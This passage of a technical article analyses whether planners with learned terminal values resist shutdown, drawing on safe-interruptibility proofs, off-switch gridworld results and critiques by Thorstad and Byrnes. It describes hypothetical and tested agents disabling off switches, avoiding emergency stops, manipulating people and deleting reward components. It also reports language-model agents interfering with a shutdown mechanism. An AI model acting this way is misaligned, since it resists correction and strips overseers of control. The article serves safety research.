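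Krakovna and Kramar assume a drastic change of situation, but Gunter and colleagues also study small ones. They prove that if every nearly optimal policy shuts down within some expected number of steps, then policies somewhat closer to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment take at most about one step longer. The exception is an environment where the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Creating such a state can be an arbitrarily small change, and it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. Their theorem could cover an agent that accepts shutdown because it discounts the future heavily, but not the robot with a gamma of 0.99, which resists shutdown from the start.

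### Criticism of the shutdown argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that none of this gives much reason to expect that people will be unable to shut down an AI system that is about to cause a catastrophe. One objection is that agents can have many goals at once, and staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. An agent will therefore not necessarily try to stay on, all things considered, just because staying on is useful.

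The reward function in the robot example contains nothing about the operators' wishes. If disabling the switch also carried an immediate penalty of more than 88.45, the robot would leave the switch alone at any H. It would be safe in this respect because of what its objective contains, even though its terminal value would still extend just as far into the future.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, Thornley shows that the agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does. The robot fits this description. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog would rather eat something it has found on the street, but it drops the thing when told to. People who urgently want to stop a machine also probably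 have a reason, so an agent that cares about the outcome should treat their request as evidence. The robot would comply if the request convinced it that carrying on would earn less than about 0.1 per step. But this reply works only if the agent's reward goes down when things go badly for people. A robot that earns 1 per step regardless of how people fare learns only that it has 10 steps left.

Thorstad's criticism of Krakovna and Kramar is the most convincing of the three. If an agent were equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, training could teach it nothing about new situations. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Trained networks also generalize from features that situations have in common, so an agent that has learned to honor some shutdown requests will probably honor similar ones.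 This undermines n/(n + 1) as a prediction, but it does not show that a particular value function generalizes correctly, and Thorstad accepts that it may be worth training agents on many more shutdown requests.

All of these objections depend on what an agent values or believes, not on whether its plan is short. A developer who wanted to use them to defend a planner with a terminal value would have to examine what the value function has learned.

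### LeCun's critic

A prominent proposal for building much more capable machines also combines short plans with a learned estimate of the long run. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then at Meta, describes an agent that plans to keep its "cost" low, where cost works like negative reward. The cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed by the designers and measures how bad the present state is, for example because the battery is low or the agent is damaged. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

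The agent plans by model predictive control, in which one module proposes actions, a learned world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The critic is meant "to anticipate long-term outcomes with minimal use of the onerous world model", and TD-MPC has a terminal value for the same reason. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* likewise describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing intrinsic cost over the long run.

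LeCun's proposal differs from the planners described so far in two ways. First, it adds the critic's prediction to the cost of every simulated state, not just the last one, so predicted future cost enters the score several times. Second, in the simplest training scheme, the critic predicts the intrinsic cost at a single later moment, though LeCun mentions predicting discounted future costs as a more complex option. The proposal leaves this choice open, and how far ahead the critic predicts would depend on it.

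Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that such an agent would have reasons to escape human control. He starts from hunger, pain and curiosity, three likely components of the intrinsic cost. If low charge raises this cost and people might decline to recharge the agent, it has a reason to charm them into doing it or, better, to make sure it never has to ask. The same applies to people who might hurt it or give it nothing interesting to do. Unless these problems are about to happen, they fall beyond the horizon of a short plan and can influence it only through the critic.

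Byrnes thinks dropping the three drives would not solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn anything, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines implementing these with a network trained on human ratings of video, but objects that the agent could earn excellent scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin.

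Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, the critic would have to estimate the cost of plans unlike any it was trained on. If it wrongly predicts a very low cost for one of them, a planner that searches widely for low-cost plans is likely to find it. The agent would still have reasons to avoid shutdown until it reached the outcome of that plan.

Readers of the essay mostly disputed details. One pointed out that the intrinsic cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a situation, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make unfamiliar scenes easier to judge, but thought people would then struggle to label descriptions they could not read. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate those descriptions into text, and letting the world model change slowly enough for people to keep up. A third said the design could also fail if the critic never learned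 to estimate future cost well, or if the module that proposes actions learned to pursue something other than a low cost estimate from the critic.

The fixed intrinsic cost in LeCun's design could help, because it scores simulated states directly. Meta AI's summary lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints among the examples of what it covers. A large penalty for disabling a switch could therefore count against a plan even if the critic had never encountered that penalty, as long as the agent would disable the switch within the simulated steps and the cost module detected this. If the violation would come later, only the critic could count it. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, describes how that can go wrong. In most designs of this type, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't influence what the agent currently wants,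 so a sufficiently capable agent might delete that part before it is ever triggered.

Byrnes names LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, among the groups pursuing this approach. The later essay also addresses the objection that trained agents do not literally maximize their reward. Byrnes accepts that they maximize it imperfectly and that some may not acquire long-term goals. But like Carlsmith, Byrnes thinks people will want agents with long-term goals, and expects developers to treat the lack of such goals as a defect and keep working until they fix it.

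## How training decides how far ahead the value looks

A value function learns to match its training targets, so how far ahead it looks depends on how much of the future those targets include. Developers can change this without changing the planning horizon H by adjusting the discount factor, the way training handles time limits, any cap on the number of steps the value covers, or the experience the agent learns from.

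### The discount factor

Bootstrapping multiplies a distant reward by gamma for each step between it and the state being valued. The last column of this table gives the share of discounted return that arrives after a three-step plan has ended, for an agent that earns the same reward at every step.

| Gamma | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Share of return after step 3 |
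|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 74% | 99% |

Gamma also appears in the planner's score, but lowering it only there does not change what the value function estimates. For example, the robot with a single chance to disable its off switch complies when gamma is below about 0.869. But if the planner uses a gamma of 0.8 with a value function learned at 0.99, and H is 5, disabling the switch scores 34.3 and working scores 5.0. The planner's lower gamma reduces the weight of the terminal value, but that value still includes reward from far in the future.

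Hansen and colleagues set TD-MPC2's discount factor separately for each task, according to the number of decisions T in an episode:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{5}{T}, \text{ kept between } 0.95 \text{ and } 0.995$$

The effective horizon is then a fifth of the episode, but never less than 20 steps or more than 200. In DMControl, a set of tasks in which simulated bodies walk, swim or balance, an episode has 500 decisions, so the effective horizon is 100 steps and gamma is 0.99. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, an episode has 100 decisions, so the effective horizon is 20 steps and gamma is 0.95. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead in both, so its effective horizon is about 33 times its planning horizon in DMControl and about 7 times in Meta-World.

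The vocabulary can hide this difference. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use "planning horizon" for 1/(1 - gamma), so their "shallow planning" means a low discount factor, not a small number of simulated steps. They also give a reason to lower gamma that is unrelated to safety. When an agent has learned its model of the world from little data, a lower gamma can produce better behavior, especially if the agent cannot observe everything that matters, although it also makes the agent neglect some later reward.

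In any problem with finitely many states and actions, however, raising gamma stops changing the optimal policy once gamma exceeds a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. For the robot with a single chance to disable its switch, this threshold is the 0.869 given above, so all three values of gamma in the table lead to the same choice.

### When an episode runs out of time

Agents usually train in episodes, each of which ends with a reset to some starting state. An episode may end because the robot has fallen over or finished its task and can earn nothing more, which is termination. It may also end only because a time limit has run out, which is truncation. If r is the last reward and s' the last state, the target for the state before it is

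$$y = r \quad \text{(termination)}$$

$$y = r + \gamma V(s') \quad \text{(truncation)}$$

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later. If it counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race will go on, which is slower but safer. The Gymnasium software, a widely used interface between learning programs and simulated tasks, reports termination and truncation as separate signals. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them.

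*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice matters. The paper's experiment placed an agent on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of −1, and standing still gave 0. Episodes started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps, and gamma was 0.99.

An agent that treated the time limit as termination and did not receive the remaining time as an input always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. When it did receive the remaining time, it went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stood still. An agent that treated the limit as truncation always headed for the goal worth 50. It learned routes longer than any episode because the episodes overlapped. It learned the values of cells near the goal from episodes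 that started there, then used those values to update cells further away when episodes that started further out ran out of time.

The first agent prefers nearby goals because its training averaged updates that included later reward with updates that didn't. About a third of the updates for a cell came from the last step of an episode and left out later reward, so the next cell's value counted for only two thirds of 0.99, or 0.66. With truncation, an agent two steps from the small goal and five steps from the large one values going to the small goal at 17.8 and going to the large one at 43.1. With termination, those values fall to 11.5 and 6.9.

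For an agent that does not know the time, counting time limits as termination works like an extra discount rather than a cutoff at the end of the episode. If the agent is equally likely to visit a state at any point in a 200-step episode, one update in 200 on average leaves out future rewards, so a gamma of 0.99 behaves like 0.985. The effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 67.

The learned value stops counting rewards at the time limit only if training treats the limit as termination and the agent knows how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. An agent that knows the time left waits until the last step and then jumps, because the penalties would come after the deadline. They saw similar behavior in Hopper, a simulated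 one-legged robot that has to move forward. With 300-step episodes, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

Treating the time limit as truncation instead let a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learn to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Its value function need not have looked a million steps ahead, because hopping for hours only requires the robot to avoid, at every step, movements that would soon make it fall. With gamma at 0.99, as in a similar test with 300-step episodes, reward 500 steps away has almost no weight. The three-step grid is better evidence that a value can look past the end of an episode.

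*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested truncation with a different training method and also found significant improvements, especially for simulated bodies that often reached the time limit. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes the opposite mistake in robotics, which is to count every robot that ran out of time as having failed. The value function then underestimates how well the robot would have done with more time.

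Training now normally uses the last state's value when an episode reaches a time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this standard practice in off-policy learning, which estimates the value of a policy other than the one that produced the data. Training software also cuts long episodes into batches, and *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for computing training targets, adds a continuation value at those cuts too. TD-MPC2 trains on tasks with a fixed episode length and no termination, and its target always includes the estimate for the next state. Its value function therefore estimates reward beyond the end of every episode, even when episodes last only 100 decisions, so short training episodes do not by themselves make the value short-sighted.

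The same setting can change how an agent responds to human intervention. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who could end the episode by triggering an emergency stop. In one test, they coded each stop as termination and removed the penalty for being stopped. Without the penalty, the lander should have kept its initial behavior, but it learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers explain that a terminated episode offers no further reward, and that this loss outweighed everything else. Their main method codes a stop as truncation, so the value of the next state still counts.

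### Values that cover a fixed number of steps

Developers can also limit the value function directly. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate value function for each number of remaining steps. The value for K steps comes from the value for K - 1 steps:

$$V^K(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V^{K-1}(s') \right], \qquad V^0(s) = 0$$

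If outcomes are random, the bracket again contains an average. $V^1$ is the best immediate reward, $V^2$ is the best total reward over two steps, and so on. This is still bootstrapping, but each value function learns only from one with a shorter horizon, down to $V^0$, which is zero. An ordinary value function learns from its own estimates, so information about reward can travel back any number of steps.

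Now suppose that a planner simulates H steps and adds an exact K-step value. Applying the equation once for each simulated step, as with the Bellman equation, gives the score of the best plan:

$$\max_{a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V^K(s_H) \right] = V^{H+K}(s_0)$$

The planner therefore looks exactly H + K steps ahead and makes the same choices as a truncated planner that simulates all H + K steps. When H is 5, the robot with a single chance to disable its switch complies if K is 7 and disables the switch if K is 8. The robot replans at every step, counting H + K steps from the present, so the point where its planning ends keeps moving forward.

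A K-step value differs from the infinite-horizon value of the same policy by at most $\gamma^K R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $R_{max}$ is 1, this bound is about 37 when K is 100 and less than 1 when K is 500. A fixed horizon also allows a $\gamma$ of 1, because a sum of rewards over finitely many steps is always finite.

De Asis and colleagues wanted more stable training, not safer agents. They first tested their method on a well-known seven-state problem in which every reward is zero, yet the value estimates from ordinary off-policy bootstrapping can grow without limit. With a horizon of 100 steps, their method consistently settled on the correct value of zero across 1,000 runs.

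They also tested it in a maze where a random action replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time and every step carried a penalty of 1. They compared horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps. The agent did badly with 8 and best with 16, although even an optimal agent needs about 62 steps on average to get out. This is probably because the shortest route takes 14 steps, so 16 steps is just long enough for the value at the start to reflect reaching the exit, and 8 is too short. Longer horizons probably add mostly noise from the random actions. An agent can therefore finish a task that takes much longer than its value horizon.

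In a simulated moon landing, a neural network with a horizon of 64 steps improved more steadily than DQN, a standard method with an ordinary value function. None of these agents planned with a model, so the experiments do not show how well a fixed-horizon value works as a terminal value. An agent that uses fixed-horizon values to choose actions has to learn one for every horizon from 1 to K, because the best action may differ from one horizon to the next. But the calculations can run in parallel, and a single network can produce all the estimates.

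### What the training data leave out

An ordinary value function with a high gamma can still miss distant consequences if they never occurred in training. Suppose the robot never disabled its switch during training. No update corrected the network's estimate for the state with the switch disabled, so its output there depends on how it generalizes from other states. If it generalizes from states in which the robot has five steps left, it might output about 5, and the robot has no reason to disable the switch. It might output 100 or more if it generalizes from states in a long uninterrupted run.

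Researchers have found learned values that are too low and others that are too high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on a better agent's episodes in a task where a simulated dog runs. When trained without the planner, the value function gave every episode nearly the same value, which was much too low, apparently because the training data never included the actions that lead to high returns. When trained with the planner, its estimates were still too low, but by much less, because the planner's random action sequences made the agent explore more. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), by contrast, found that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values. It attributes this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the learned policy, whose value the network estimates.

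Short simulations can create such errors when developers use them to produce training data. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, plus simulations that run a few steps from recorded states. Some states can appear only at the end of a simulation. Their values enter the targets for earlier states, but training never corrects those values because no simulation continues from these final states. The agent then learns to prefer the final states whose values the network overestimates, and the error spreads to other states.

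This happened even when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect one, and the agents failed completely in most environments. In one walking task, no simulated reward was above 10, but the values grew as if rewards were around 100 million. The agents also appeared to seek out the states at the edge of the simulations. Even with short simulations, they were pursuing future reward, although that reward did not exist. In a small test environment, correcting only the values of the edge states fixed the problem.

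More varied experience helps. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different states, because a time limit may otherwise keep the agent from exploring most of its environment. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated walker that always started in nearly the same pose. It scored about 2,460 from that pose, but only 10 when it started with its joints at random angles. A walker trained from random angles scored 585 when tested from them. A simulated cheetah did about equally well either way. These scores measure the agents' behavior, not the accuracy of their value functions.

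Another option is to make the planner cautious about states that the training data did not cover. In an experiment on recorded data from 80 tasks, Hansen and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a plan's score when TD-MPC2's several Q-functions disagreed about the states along the way. A small penalty improved average performance and a large one reduced it. Such a penalty would discourage the robot from disabling its switch only if the Q-functions disagreed about what follows, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

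## Whether the learned value registers being switched off

The robot disabled its off switch because its learned terminal value was 4.90 for a robot with five steps left and 100 for a robot with a disabled switch. The robot could learn the 4.90 only if its training targets included what happens after operators switch it off. Some training methods leave that out, and the resulting value covers just as long a future but gives the robot no reason to resist being switched off.

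### Interruptions as overrides

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside, although its designers would rather have it fetch boxes.

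Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. When an operator signals, a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still, replaces the agent's usual policy. An agent is safely interruptible if, under any pattern of interruptions, its usual policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

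The definition allows the agent to ignore some signals at first, because an agent that always obeyed might never try its own actions in certain situations, but the probability of obeying must rise toward 1. The schedule 1 - 1/log(t) satisfies the proofs, and under it the agent still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and a faster one may be enough in practice.

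None of this is necessary for an agent that has finished learning, because its developers can train it without interruptions and add the override afterward. The difficulty arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### One interrupted step under two learning rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning action values. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken some of the way toward a target:

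$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:} \quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{next})$$

Here $a_{next}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best available next action, even if the agent takes a different one.

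Suppose the robot values working at 100 and standing still for one step at 99. It works and earns 1, and would work again on the next step, but its operators make it stand still. Q-learning's target for the first step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so its estimate for working stays the same. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01, so its estimate for working falls. If the operators keep holding the robot in place, Sarsa's target for standing still is 0.99 times its own current estimate, which therefore shrinks toward zero. Q-learning's target for standing still remains 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, because it uses the value of working on the next step even when the robot is held in place.

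Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while choosing the action with the highest estimate more and more consistently. The robot therefore has to sometimes work in situations where its operators usually stop it, or nothing would correct its estimate of the value of working there.

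Sarsa can fail under the same conditions. In one counterexample, the discount factor gamma is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is or 1 per step on a route through a second state. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If operators interrupt the agent in the second state at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid that state. A small change to Sarsa's target fixes this. The target uses a next action drawn from the agent's usual policy, whether or not the agent carries it out.

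A long-term planner can also be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong consider an ideal planner that no real computer could run, but that can learn to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a program could describe. They prove that it can meet a weaker version of the definition, in which its average shortfall goes to zero over time.

### The robot's choice again

Suppose the robot learns by Q-learning and its operators stop it only by overriding its actions. Running is then worth 100 whether the switch is live or disabled. With H at 5 and one chance to disable the switch, working scores 4.90 + 95.10 = 100. Disabling the switch scores 98.01, because the robot loses two steps of reward and gains nothing. The robot therefore chooses to work at any gamma between 0 and 1, even though its value function includes reward hundreds of steps away.

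The proof does not cover a shutdown that is part of the environment, such as a robot losing power, because the robot then takes no actions to override. If the training data record the shutdown as termination, Q-learning learns the low value of a live switch just as Sarsa does, and working scores 9.56 again. The simulated lunar lander that learned to avoid emergency stops was trained on such data. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, also studies an overseer that ends a learner's run when the learner proposes something harmful, and derives how small the learner's reward for care must be, compared with its other reward, for the learner to switch the overseer off.

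The learned model can also restore the incentive to disable the switch. Suppose the value function ignores overrides, but the planner's model correctly predicts that the robot will earn nothing once they begin. This could happen if developers write the operators' schedule into the model. If the switch stays within reach and the overrides begin in two steps, disabling the switch earns three rewards within the plan, compared with two for working.

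| Situation (H = 5, gamma 0.99) | Keep working | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the value nor the plan includes the interruption | 100 | 98.01 |
| The value includes a real shutdown in 10 steps | 9.56 | 98.01 |
| Only the model predicts the interruption, two steps away | 97.09 | 98.01 |

In the last case, the terminal value adds 95.10 to every plan, so the robot makes the same choices as a truncated planner. Limiting H improves safety here because the terminal value no longer supplies the reward that the short plan leaves out.

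An agent that ignores interruptions does not prepare for them, which is a problem when they are routine. A robot that expects to keep running, for example, has no reason to put down a pot of hot soup before it stops. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that operators interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They would want the agent to prepare, for instance by finishing or securing its work, and they say this may require a completely different solution.

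The guarantee also does not carry over directly to several agents that learn at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely so that Adam stops interrupting. Interrupting Adam's car changes what Bob's car experiences, even if nobody ever overrides Bob's car.

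### The off-switch gridworld and later tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent in a simulated warehouse has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. On one square of the corridor, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends at the 100-step limit, which gives a score of -100. The agent can prevent the interruption by first taking a detour to step on a button.

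Two neural-network agents were trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. This result depended on a small change to Rainbow's code, which made it learn from the action executed during an interruption instead of the action it chose. For example, the agent might choose "left", toward the goal, while the override made it move "up", which kept it in place. If "left" had been recorded, moving left would have appeared to fail half the time, and the interruption would have looked like a feature of the corridor.

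Leike and colleagues also disabled a standard part of Rainbow that adds up several observed rewards before using a value estimate, because it makes the agent partly on-policy. In another of their environments, using three observed rewards was enough to change what Rainbow learned.

Four years later, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the off-switch test with a slightly altered grid and four simpler methods. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered. Empirical Sarsa disabled the switch, as did evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they collect. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy, so this distinction alone does not determine whether a method disables the switch. The two kinds of Sarsa differ in their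 targets, since Virtual Sarsa uses the next action its policy selects and Empirical Sarsa uses the one actually carried out.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which left the switch alone, had a related weakness. In a second grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Both methods drank it, because their targets ignored the later random actions just as they ignored overrides. The other two methods avoided it. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer could make Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action it chose instead of the random one that replaced it. Recording actions this way would have spoiled Rainbow's result.

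In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and kept getting caught. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable despite earning less, because they make the flaw obvious.

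Recent shutdown tests often use language models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an evaluation in which some tool-using models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cautions that, in its own simpler test, a model's choice to keep running does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. Such tests show how an agent behaves, but they cannot show whether a planner's learned terminal value includes the cost of being switched off.

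### What TD-MPC and MuZero would learn

TD-MPC's target closely resembles Virtual Sarsa's, because Hansen and colleagues compute it from the next action the learned policy would choose, whatever the robot actually does. An override on the next step therefore does not directly lower the target. The target has the right form for ignoring interruptions, but the theorems do not guarantee that a neural network trained on it will do so.

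It also matters which action the training program records. TD-MPC's program stores the action its planner selected, which is also the action the robot carries out, since nobody overrides the robots in these experiments. If operators added an override between the program and the motors, the unmodified program would store "work" next to a reward of zero and a robot standing still. The value function and the model could then both learn that working fails when the switch is live. To prevent this, a developer would have to store the executed action, as Leike and colleagues did for Rainbow.

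In Atari games, MuZero's target starts with ten observed rewards, so it includes much more of what happened. Suppose the robot learned this way, with gamma at 0.99, and overrides began in two steps and lasted at least eight steps. Even if the value at the end of those ten steps were still 100, the target would be 1.99 + 90.44 = 92.43, less than the 98.01 for disabling the switch. In board games, the target includes the effect of every override on who wins. A shutdown that ended the episode would count too, because Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero to treat an ended episode as a state it never leaves.

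Developers have tried to reduce this dependence on past behavior, though to improve accuracy, not safety. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) uses fewer observed rewards when the data come from an older policy, then runs a new search from the point where those rewards end. Fewer overrides would then affect the learned value. But *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) found that using five observed rewards seemed to help MuZero more than the outdated behavior hurt it. Making the value ignore interruptions could therefore reduce performance somewhat.

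### Whether the value can distinguish a live switch

A terminal value can favor disabling the switch only if it gives different numbers for a live switch and a disabled one. If its input does not show whether the switch is live, it adds the same amount to both plans, whether that amount is 5 or 100. The robot in the single-chance example then chooses as a truncated planner would and keeps working instead of disabling the switch.

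This could happen by accident, because neither TD-MPC's model nor MuZero's has to preserve everything in the observation. If nobody used the switch during training, its condition would not have affected reward, and either model might fail to represent it. But once operators start switching the robot off, the switch's condition helps predict reward, so further training tends to make the model represent it.

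Removing the switch from the camera image may not be enough either. For Atari, MuZero's input includes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. A network given a similar history could detect from the robot's recent movements that the robot has just disabled the switch. A developer would have to test whether the value changes with the state of the switch, including when only the robot's actions a few steps earlier reveal that state.

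## What trained planners show about search, value and error

Most of the off-switch calculations assume an exact terminal value, but trained robots and game programs have only approximate ones. Researchers can test how much these planners depend on their values by removing the value or reducing the simulation and seeing what the agent can still do.

### Planning without a terminal value

Hansen and colleagues compared TD-MPC, which simulates five steps and adds a learned value, with a planner that simulated ten steps and added no terminal value. The ten-step planner used the actual simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were perfect. It did well at walking and running, where the agent earns reward for every bit of progress. It tended to fail when rewards were sparse, where the agent earns nothing until it has largely solved the task.

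Hansen and colleagues attribute these failures to the limited horizon. To save computing time, they also cut the planner's search from six rounds of 512 action sequences to four rounds of 200, so the weaker search may explain part of the gap, though an inaccurate model cannot.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers on a real industrial robot arm. The arm had to move back and forth between two targets separated by a thin fixed rod. Both controllers planned ten steps, or half a second, ahead and began each optimization from the same initial guess. The only difference was that one added a learned value.

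The arm went over the rod and reached the target when the controller used the learned terminal value, but otherwise it tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. The successful controller at first accumulated penalties faster than the one that got stuck, because the detour required higher speeds and more force. It incurred a definite penalty within its planning horizon for a benefit beyond that horizon, as the robot did when it gave up two rewards to disable its off switch.

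Training optimized at most five steps at a time. In each of 500 rounds, the network learned the cost of the best five-step plan plus the previous round's value for the plan's last state. By the final round, its value estimates could therefore reflect costs up to 2,500 steps ahead.

A learned value does not always help. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, language models wrote and revised training algorithms under a rule that forbade bootstrapping. One of the best algorithms trains a policy to imitate short plans. Adding a learned value to the score of those plans lowered peak performance in all three environments tested, including a simulated moon landing, where it fell from 241 to 195. But results varied less from run to run.

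The researchers had selected and tuned this algorithm to work without a terminal value, so the test was not neutral. But the algorithm also got a car out of a valley in about 106 steps without a terminal value, and that task gives no reward for partial progress. A trained agent can therefore sometimes reach distant goals without a terminal value.

### Changing the planning horizon

If the value supplies most of an agent's foresight, shortening the plan should do limited damage. Jordana and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so that it has to swing back and forth several times first. They kept the learned value and changed only H:

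| Planning horizon (steps) | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 4.41 |

On the pendulum task, cutting the planning horizon from 20 steps to one raised the cost by less than 4%. A one-step plan is too short to show that swinging away from the top will later help the pendulum reach it, so that information must have come from the learned terminal value.

The longer plans still helped. Jordana and colleagues ran a simulated arm from 1,000 random starting positions and compared its costs with those of a controller that planned far enough ahead to be nearly optimal. Longer horizons brought the costs closer together, even when the researchers trained the value network directly on nearly correct answers. This suggests that the longer plans were making up for the network's own limited precision.

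Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC with a planning horizon H of 5, then varied H after training. More planning generally helped a simulated four-legged robot walk, a task where each action sets 12 numbers. It made relatively little difference in tasks with simple dynamics, such as balancing a pole on a cart. When they switched the planner off and let the learned policy act alone, the policy generally did worse than the planner, especially when actions had many dimensions.

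With its planning horizon cut to zero, TD-MPC would act directly from its learned policy. This policy chooses actions without simulating their outcomes, but it was trained to pick actions with high Q values, which estimate long-run return. The agent would therefore be less capable but still have a long-run objective.

### Shallow search in MuZero and chess without search

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick and colleagues, 2020) examined what search contributes to MuZero. According to the summary in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), searching during play did not significantly improve on the policy network alone in most of the environments, even with a large search. Search mattered mainly during training, when it produced more informative games and better targets. Simple, shallow searches also often did as well as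 more complex ones.

Later work supports part of this. A modified search cited by He and colleagues lets MuZero play Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move, compared with the original 800. But in their own experiments on pole balancing, simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout, agents did substantially better throughout training when they searched than when they used their policy networks alone.

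He and colleagues pointed out that this advantage might come from the value network, which rates the positions at the edge of the search tree. In another experiment, they replaced its ratings with the results of random play inside the learned model. With enough simulations, search still improved on the policy network in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. So, at least in Breakout, search seems to have been useful only with the value network's ratings.

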